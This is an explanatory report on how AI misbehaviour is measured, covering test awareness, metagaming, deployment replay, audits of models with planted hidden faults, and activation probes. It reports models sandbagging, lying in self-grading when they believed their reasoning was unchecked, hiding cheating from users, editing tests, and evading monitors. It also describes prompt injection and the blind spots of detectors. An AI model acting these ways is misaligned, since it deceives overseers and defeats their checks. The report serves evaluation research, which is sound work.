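Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and acknowledges that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. The company is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts. It also intends to keep using evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring of models in use.

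### Unspoken awareness is an undetected case

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of runs in which it mentions a test can understate the share in which it recognises one. Counts of detected violations need the same caution. The sensitivity of this measure is the proportion of runs with recognition in which the model mentions the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The card warns that the newer model may either recognise tests less often or show its recognition less. The same percentages would result if both models recognised 60% of the tests, but GPT-5.5 mentioned it in 72% of those cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%.

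Other results in the card show how much such a rate depends on the evaluator and the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in 3.2% of runs in one sabotage test and 9% in another. OpenAI's monitor detected slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. This is compatible with Apollo's result, because metagaming is a broader category than awareness of an alignment test, and OpenAI used different tests. A model might think less about whether it is in an alignment test and more about how somebody will score its work.

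Simple arithmetic shows why the hidden share matters. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and let *s* be its violation rate in those runs divided by its rate in the others. If it never suspects a test in real use and otherwise behaves there as it does in unrecognised tests, then

test-to-use ratio = 1 − *q* × (1 − *s*)

In the worst case, the model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, so *s* is 0. If the model mentions every test it recognises, and does so in 43% of tests, the ratio of its violation rate in the test to its rate in use is 0.57. The rate in use is then about 1.75 times the test rate. If the share is 16%, the rate in use is only about 1.2 times the test rate. But if the model recognises 95% of tests and mentions only some of them, the rate in use is 20 times the test rate.

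The formula also shows that recognition can be widespread and still distort a test's results only slightly. If Sonnet 5 recognises 95% of tests but breaks rules 80% as often in those runs as in the others, the ratio is 0.81. Anthropic's claim of modest behavioural effects would then be compatible with a high rate of awareness. The calculation assumes that recognition is unrelated to how tempted the model is to break rules. If a model is most likely to recognise the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, the true ratio is lower.

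A wrong guess about a test's purpose can also distort the result in the other direction. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. If a model treats a test as a check of obedience, it may carry out a dangerous instruction that it would refuse in real use, which would make *s* greater than 1.

### What the metagaming study found

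In a March 2026 study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked at metagaming because it was often impossible to tell whether a model believed it was being tested. Its reasoning might switch between "evaluation" and "training", or consider hidden graders without settling on either. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about how its work is checked.

They traced the behaviour to a stage in o3's development when OpenAI was training it only to solve problems. The training included no alignment tests, yet the share of alignment test runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply started to call everything an alignment test. Longer reasoning did not cause the rise, because metagaming in Log Falsification increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same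 length.

In both versions of Sandbagging QA, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation. In the first version a high score would prevent its deployment, and in the second a low score would. Awareness increased over training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform. A rate of awareness measured without such a reason may therefore be a poor guide to awareness in tests that supply one.

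OpenAI then gave o3 its ordinary alignment training and released it. The later anti-scheming experiment started from this released model.

| Test | Metagaming, late in capability training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late in capability training | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
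| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the two tests with figures for both, metagaming and misconduct moved in the same direction. In Log Falsification, misconduct almost vanished when the metagaming disappeared, though it should have risen if reasoning about graders always restrained the model. o3 may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may still have reasoned about graders but no longer written this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which explanation is right and are working on ways to find out.

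Readers can miss metagaming even when a model writes it down. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be checking its work. In the anti-scheming tests, it used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. The researchers needed extensive manual review to identify this vocabulary. A search for the word "test" would have missed much of it, and a model that used such private terms more often could appear less aware of being tested.

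Training a model not to metagame would make the problem worse if the model learned to hide the reasoning instead. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore want to check other detection methods against the reasoning that models still write down, while this is possible. Some early signs suggest that it may not remain possible. According to the GPT-5.6 card, Sol could follow instructions to alter the form of its reasoning in 1.3% of cases at a length of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. That is still rare, and the UK institute found that Sol could not yet reliably sustain subtle hidden reasoning without being detected.

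### When a model believes nobody is watching

A model's good behaviour can be conditional even if the model never considers whether it is being tested. It may behave well, both in tests and in real use, because it expects somebody to read its logs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working where privacy rules limit data retention. The model might conclude that nobody will review its actions later, and therefore misbehave.

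Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it expects to be monitored and in 20% when it does not. If it expects monitoring in 95% of test runs but only half of real ones, its true violation rate is about 2% in the test and 10.5% in use. The test-to-use ratio is 0.19, even though the model does no reasoning about whether it is in a test.

An evaluator can look for such a difference by running the same tasks twice, telling the model once that somebody is monitoring it and once that nobody is. A large gap would show that the model's conduct depends on whether it believes it is being monitored. A small gap would be harder to interpret, since the model may not believe what it is told, particularly the rather suspicious claim that nobody is monitoring it.

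Apollo asked o3 to grade a transcript in which o3 itself had underperformed on purpose, and told it that it would not be deployed if this was discovered. The developers also claimed that they could not check its internal reasoning. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it suspected, correctly, that the situation was a test of its alignment. In rare cases it believed that its reasoning could not be checked and deliberately gave the wrong verdict.

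The UK institute observed something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol without telling the model that it was unmonitored. It gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets to see how it would behave when cheating was tempting. Sol showed signs of anticipating how somebody might check its work, and in some cases seemed to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid those checks. In its reasoning, Sol often described its strategy as cheating, but it played this down or left it out when reporting to the user.

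## OpenAI's comparison of a safety test with real use

Suppressing a model's recognition of tests shows how it behaves in an altered test, but it may still behave differently in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared six models' test results with the same models' behaviour with real users, which they could do because they ran the study at OpenAI. All six models behaved worse in the test, although evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

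### How the comparison worked

The test measures whether an agent respects a warning it encounters partway through a long task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the real cases came from de-identified logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Hsu and Arnesen matched cases by the kind of decision the agent faced. They define the gap as the difference between a model's performance in the test and on real decisions "that test a comparable distinction". So a test case and its real counterpart can involve different tasks, as long as both require the agent to decide whether to heed a warning. The agent succeeds if it heeds the warning.

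Infobae reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, depending on the model. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated.

If each ignored warning counts as a violation, the test-to-use ratio was above 1 for all six models. How far above depends on the violation rates as well as the gap. A gap of 37.4 points could mean that a model ignored 90% of warnings in the test and 52.6% in use, a ratio of 1.7. It could also mean 40% and 2.6%, a ratio of about 15. The gap does set a minimum, however. If the model ignores a share *v* of warnings in the test and the gap is *g*, then

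test-to-use ratio = *v* / (*v* − *g*)

This is smallest when *v* is 100%, so the ratio was at least 1.6 for the model with the largest gap and at least 1.1 for the model with the smallest.

In a December post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes the result more narrowly, as a finding about models that do a lot of metagaming. Hsu and Arnesen also write that "some models" did substantially worse in the test. All six did worse in the test, but the difference may be modest for some of them.

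### Why the guessed purpose matters

A model that recognises a test may still misjudge its purpose. When the models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, according to Infobae. When they mistook it for a test of resistance to *prompt injection*, they succeeded in 22.8%. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

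The two purposes call for opposite behaviour. Suppose an agent is clearing disk space and finds a note that says not to delete a certain folder. If a colleague wrote the note, the agent should keep the folder. If an attacker planted it, the agent should ignore it and continue clearing space. An agent that suspects an injection test may delete the folder because it is trying to behave safely, and the evaluator will record a violation.

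These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. Some warnings may have looked less genuine than others, which would make a model more likely both to suspect an injection and to carry on. A model may also have decided to ignore the warning and then found a reason. Hsu and Arnesen addressed this with an experiment, in which telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

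So the guess can affect behaviour. The evidence that awareness by itself has no effect is weaker, because all six models already mentioned being evaluated in most test cases. Telling them so added new information in a minority of cases at most, which left little room for a difference to appear. In the experiment on o3's reasoning, thoughts about being tested made covert actions rarer. But those thoughts may have suggested what the test was about, in which case the two findings are consistent.

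The same level of awareness can raise or lower a violation count. Suppose a model ignores 50% of warnings when it does not suspect a test, never suspects one in real use, and recognises 70% of test cases as tests. As in the study, it ignores 38.7% of warnings after a correct guess and 77.2% after a wrong one. If half of its guesses are correct, it ignores about 56% of warnings in the test, and the test-to-use ratio is 1.1. If 90% are correct, it ignores about 45%, and the ratio is 0.9. The effects cancel when about 71% of the guesses are correct.

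The example also shows how a model's test results can improve without the model becoming safer. If a new version guesses correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%, its recorded violation rate falls by 11 points while its behavior in real use stays the same. Keeping the same detector does not prevent this, because the model really does commit fewer violations in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in Apollo's sandbagging test suggest that wrong guesses are common enough for this to matter.

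### The right order with the wrong rates

Although the test understated how well every model behaved, models that scored better on it also tended to do better in use, according to OpenAI. A test's rates can be wrong while its ranking is right, as in this invented example:

| | Violation rate in the test | Violation rate in use | Test-to-use ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Model B | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
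| Model C | 55% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Model D | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |

A company that wants the model with the fewest violations would choose Model A from either column. A company willing to use any model that violates rules in at most 20% of real cases would reject all four models if it relied on the test, even though A and B are acceptable. A single conversion factor would not correct the test rates. Dividing them all by 3, the ratio for Model A, would put Model D at 25%, half its real rate.

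The published gaps suggest that the test ranks models reliably only when their success rates in use are far apart. The largest and smallest gaps differ by 27.2 points. If the model with the largest gap succeeds more often in use than the model with the smallest, but by less than 27.2 points, the test will rank it lower. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so a good model could rank too low because it guessed the objective wrong.

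Six models are also too few to establish a loose relationship between test results and real use. They form 15 pairs, and a test unrelated to real use would order at least 11 of them correctly about one time in seven. If the six span several generations, the later models may also do better both on the test and in real use because they are better at most things.

OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures in internal use and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour after deployment. Such tests may reflect real behaviour better than most because their designers started from real incidents.

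### Could the gap come from the comparison itself?

According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching is approximate. Cases matched by the kind of decision may not tempt an agent equally strongly. If the test cases were harder than the real ones, the models would have done worse in the test whatever they believed about it. It seems quite likely that the test cases were harder, since evaluators choose situations that tempt an agent to continue, while in ordinary coding an agent can often respect a warning and still complete its task.

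The rates for real use also depend on a detector. An evaluator who builds a test knows where the warning is and what would count as ignoring it. In a log of real work, a person or program has to find the warning and judge whether the agent's later steps went against it. Suppose a model ignores 40% of warnings in both settings, and the detector catches all of these violations in the test but only 60% in real use. The recorded rates would be 40% and 24%, even though the model behaved the same way in both settings.

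The largest gap would be hard to explain by missed violations alone. The detector would have had to miss 37.4% of the violations in use even if that model had ignored every warning in the test, and about three quarters if the model had ignored half of them. A much lower miss rate could explain the smallest gap, which was 10.2 points.

OpenAI acknowledged in December that its monitors may miss misbehaviour in real use. It added that safeguards that block actions, like those in the simulated bank, limit what it can learn about how a model would behave without them.

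These doubts apply to the size of the gap, and perhaps to its direction for some models. They do not affect the experiment with stated objectives, because it compared two versions of the test and used no data from real work.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Another approach is to build the test from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes *deployment simulation*, in which the company replays earlier ChatGPT conversations with a model it has not yet released.

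In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecasts. After release, the same graders count the same behaviour in real conversations, so the researchers can see how far off the forecasts were.

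Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5-series models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the corresponding rates in real use, although the forecasts included a software update made after the model's release.

The forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Repeating last year's rates might also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and tend to stay that way.

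Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts for GPT-5.4. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as in the previous deployment. The other used test scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and converted the scores into rates using a line fitted to earlier models' results. This conversion is reasonable for a test that ranks models correctly but gets their rates wrong.

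| Categories in which replay came closer to the actual rate | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Challenging Prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Compared with the previous rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Replay predicted best where behaviour changed, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. For categories with large changes, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts, which is about chance. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and over all 20 categories Williams and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that replay would predict better than the previous rate. They attribute this partly to a constant bias in the simulation, which reduces accuracy most where little has changed.

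The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from that environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

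A forecast can match the rate observed after release and still be far from the true rate, because the same graders produce both numbers. Suppose a grader catches half of a model's lies. If the model lies in 20 of every 100,000 replies, the grader will record about 10 in the replay and 10 after release. The two figures will match, but both will be half the true rate. Agreement between them is evidence that the test-to-use ratio is near 1, but it doesn't show how sensitive the detector is.

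Replay seemed to keep models from recognising the test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluation, compared with almost all cases from traditional tests. However, OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI uses AI auditors to search deliberately for such rare failures.

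The forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may also use a more capable model differently, and replaying old conversations cannot capture that change. The researchers found that replaying recent conversations reduced the resulting error.

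Outside evaluators have a harder time because they generally cannot see private conversations. OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough to detect a fivefold rise in some misbehaviour, but probably not a 50% rise.

### How simulated tools can reveal the simulation

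Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one session, and a new model will make different calls from the old one, so the recorded responses no longer fit. Letting the new model act on live systems could do real damage. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to write the tools' responses.

The invented responses can contradict one another. An agent might rename a file, list the folder's contents and see the old name still there. Real computers rarely do this, so the agent has reason to suspect a simulation even if the task came from a real user.

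To reduce such errors, OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to some outside sources. It then had a discriminator try to tell simulated sessions from real ones. With the extra material, the simulated sessions' win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the discriminator were guessing. OpenAI used 120,000 sessions from its employees' GPT-5.4 agents to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. As a check, it replayed GPT-5.4 sessions with GPT-5.4, and the rates of misconduct matched the real ones just about within the margin of error.

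A result near 50% shows only that one discriminator could not tell the difference. In December OpenAI warned that each generation of models becomes better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, so a simulation that seems realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Given the warnings study, how a model interprets the inconsistency also matters. An agent may carry on as usual if it attributes a garbled response to a broken tool, but it may start ignoring legitimate warnings if it suspects tampering. OpenAI plans to make the simulations more realistic and to keep checking their forecasts against live use, where the rates it measures will still depend on what its monitors can detect.

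## Audits of models with deliberately planted faults

A search of real logs cannot show how many violations it missed, because nobody knows how many the logs contain. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. A *fault* here means a disposition to misbehave, such as inventing citations on one topic, rather than a single violation. If the investigators identify 12 of 20 planted faults, their sensitivity to faults of that kind is 60%. If some of the models have no planted fault, researchers can also measure the investigators' specificity.

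### From one hidden objective to a series of audits

Later audits of this kind build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). In that study, Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents about what *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, score highly. The model began to behave in ways that would earn those high scores, and further training taught it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The study also introduced a technique that later auditors use, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply and may reveal things it would conceal as an assistant.

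Three of the four teams (75%) found the objective, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also searched the same model, so the result estimates how often a team finds that particular objective. Other objectives might be much easier or harder to find. The same people also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team of investigators tried to identify which of ten models underperformed on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues report that talking to the models was not enough to identify them. Some methods that read the models' internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming on purpose. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge, and that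 a game of this size provides no quantitative guarantees.

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person using an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. An audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch saboteurs that hide it.

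### AuditBench's 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit any number of times without remembering the answer. They planted 14 faults in models, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each fault either by training the model on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which it had shown the fault, or by training it on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the fault. They then trained the models not to confess. The lighter method had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the heavier one also penalised its earlier confessions. Combining the 14 faults with the four resulting training recipes gave 56 models.

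The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the fault. An audit succeeded if an AI judge found the right answer among the ten. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator writes messages and background instructions | 35.5% |
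| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of another auditing program's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

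The rates for text completion, user sampling and prefilling come from versions in which a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these three tools did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A low success rate can therefore be due to the investigator as well as the tool.

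The way researchers trained the model affected the success rate at least as much as the tool the investigator used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the researchers had planted the fault with documents and used the lighter concealment training. When they had used conversations and the heavier concealment training, the investigator succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

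These rates help show how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault and the audit never raises a false alarm. With a sensitivity of 58%, the audit clears 84 faulty models along with the 800 without faults, so a cleared model still has about a 10% chance of being faulty. With a sensitivity of 22.2%, the chance is about 16%, not much below the 20% chance before the audit.

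Even the 58% is generous, because one correct guess out of ten counts as a success. A developer auditing a new model would not know which guess was right and would have to investigate all ten. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which reused the AuditBench investigator on models with planted preferences, required the final report to name the specific preference, such as one for owls. A report that said only "The model seems biased" counted as a failure. But the study had told the investigator to look for some kind of preference, a hint that an auditor of a new model would not have.

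### Questioning the model

The simplest direct probe is to ask the model about its behaviour. A denial is weak evidence, since a model trained to conceal a fault will deny it. A confession can also mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues found that honesty steering often made models admit to misconduct they were not disposed to commit, and the investigator then wasted time on false leads.

Some prompts reveal a fault without mentioning it. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. By having the model write user messages, the investigator identified the fault in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16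 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had received the lighter concealment training.

Questioning a model can also fail completely to reveal a planted fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that behaved well throughout. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks, such as writing part of the model's answer for it or telling it to play a different character, and collected 100 answers per attack from each model. The faulty models showed the bad behaviour at rates indistinguishable from those of their controls.

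Kane and colleagues then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the suspected fault, but let the training change only a small share of the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that already has the fault should begin to show it more readily than one without it. When training could change 5% of the parameters, the faulty model showed the behaviour more than its control in all five pairs. When training could change too many parameters, the gap closed because both models could learn the behaviour.

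An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers the fault, but must already suspect the fault and be able to write examples of it. The auditor also needs a healthy model or a set of unrelated behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another form of direct probing changes one feature of the model's situation and measures how its behaviour responds. This can distinguish between models with the same violation count. Suppose one model is honest because its developer wants honesty, and another because it expects honesty to earn a reward from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Both have the same violation rate as long as the grader rewards honesty.

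*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition *reward-seeking*. To detect it, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

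The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what another party wanted. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users. The researchers also avoided stating the preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one example, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

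In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3, both saved during a training run meant only to improve capabilities. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
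|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A test of only the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have recorded a violation rate of 9% but missed that the opposite belief could raise it to 87%. The gap also widened in Log Falsification. The late version also followed the grader more than the early one did in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. The change was much smaller in conflicts between other parties, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whatever authority the documents described.

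Neither percentage is an estimate of how often o3 breaks promises in real use. In the early version, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original rate, so the researchers suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent. The effect on the gap is harder to predict. The versions tested also lacked the safety training OpenAI gives a model before release.

To check the method on planted faults, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other coding tests, however, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the fault being weakly planted, since the original model already favoured the grader and the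 disposition to please users was the least well learned of the three. They may be right, and the training did move the model towards users. But if researchers can blame every miss on the planted model, the audit can never show that the method has low sensitivity.

Two models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, provide a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat during training on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for its original version. For the other model it was 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

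A small gap would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a new model could show no gap either because it isn't reward-seeking or because it didn't absorb the implanted beliefs. They also expect that more capable models might recognise implanted beliefs and hide their response to them. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run.

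### Reading internal activations

A *probe* is a small program that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, and scores how likely the model is to misbehave. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violating run higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose it scores 100 clean runs and 10 violating ones. Eight clean runs get the highest scores, followed by the 10 violating runs and then the other 92 clean ones. Each violating run outranks 92 of the 100 clean runs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But if staff can tolerate only five false alarms, the threshold has to be higher than every violating run's score, so the alarm catches no violations. It would catch all ten if staff could tolerate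 eight false alarms.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something similar with a real probe. An agent running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read material containing a prompt injection, and the probe predicted whether the agent would obey it, with an AUROC of 0.922. Gao had set the threshold in advance to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker, and another version, Gao's chosen main version, caught two. With a limit of 10%, the main version caught 20 of the 38 but raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases.

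One reason for the mismatch is that the AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, while each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping false alarms to 5% of cases therefore requires a much higher threshold, so more violations will be missed.

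To set a threshold with 95% confidence that at most 5% of future clean cases will trigger an alarm, an evaluator also needs at least 59 independent clean cases, in line with the rule of three. In a second experiment, on the browser tasks of Levy and colleagues' benchmark, Gao had only 23. The procedure therefore set no threshold, so the probe raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

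These results do not show that probes are poor alarms in general. The first experiment used one small model and one type of attack, and its 38 positive cases were fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. On a separate set of high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised its sensitivity from 38% to 64% under the same 5% limit.

An investigator can also use activations to decide what to ask a model, rather than to trigger an alarm. One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents with lighter concealment training, the investigator identified this fault in 1 of 16 audits using ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 using a tool that listed active features. Some of the listed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy. On models with the heavier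 concealment training, however, investigators did slightly worse on average with tools that used activations than with ordinary chat.

### Estimating what two methods both missed

Without planted faults, evaluators can still estimate how many violations they missed if two methods search the same logs. Suppose one method finds 30 violations, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second method found 12 of the first method's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all violations, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. This is the ecologists' method of comparing two catches, called capture–recapture, and in general

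estimated total = (found by first method × found by second method) / found by both

The two methods found 38 different violations between them and missed an estimated 12 more. Because these numbers are small, the estimated total of 50 has a standard error of about 7. Evaluators also need to remove false alarms before making the estimate, because a false alarm that appears on only one list inflates the total.

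The calculation assumes that a violation found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails when both methods miss the same kinds of violation. Suppose the logs contain 100 violations, and neither method can detect 50 of them, such as the email to a barred client when the bar is recorded only in a database. The two methods could still find 30 and 20 of the other 50, with 12 in common. The estimate would again be 50, implying that the two methods together had missed 12 violations, when they had actually missed 62.

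The estimate can be too low even if both methods have some chance of finding every fault. In AuditBench, the investigator with text completion identified 86.6% and 82.6% of the faults planted with documents, depending on the concealment training. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% for those planted with conversations. Suppose two investigators separately use text completion on 100 faulty models, half of each kind. Each would find about 58 faults, and they would have about 41 in common, mostly the easier ones planted with documents. The formula would give a total of about 82, so they would conclude that they had both missed about 7 faults, when they had actually missed about 25.

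Methods with different weaknesses give better estimates of the total number of faults. With ordinary chat, the investigator found the fault of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64 audits, and the fault of withholding information to protect animals in 60 of 64. With the Petri summaries, the investigator found the first in 41 audits and the second in 37. The totals are 77 faults found with chat and 78 with the summaries. If one pairs the audits and treats the results for each fault as independent, about 46 faults would be found with both tools. The estimated total is then about 132, close to the true 128. If the two methods had specialised more sharply, they would have overlapped less and the estimate would have been too high.

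### Are planted faults like natural ones?

All these sensitivities were measured on planted faults, and natural faults may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal representations. A fault that emerges gradually over a long training run may be more diffuse.

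Anthropic's test audit caught every planted saboteur, but the company concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the breaches that began the same month. The breaches don't contradict the test audit's conclusion, because the models involved were not trying to sabotage Anthropic. However, catching three overt saboteurs was no evidence that the company's audits could find an agent that keeps going when its task leads it into somebody else's system.

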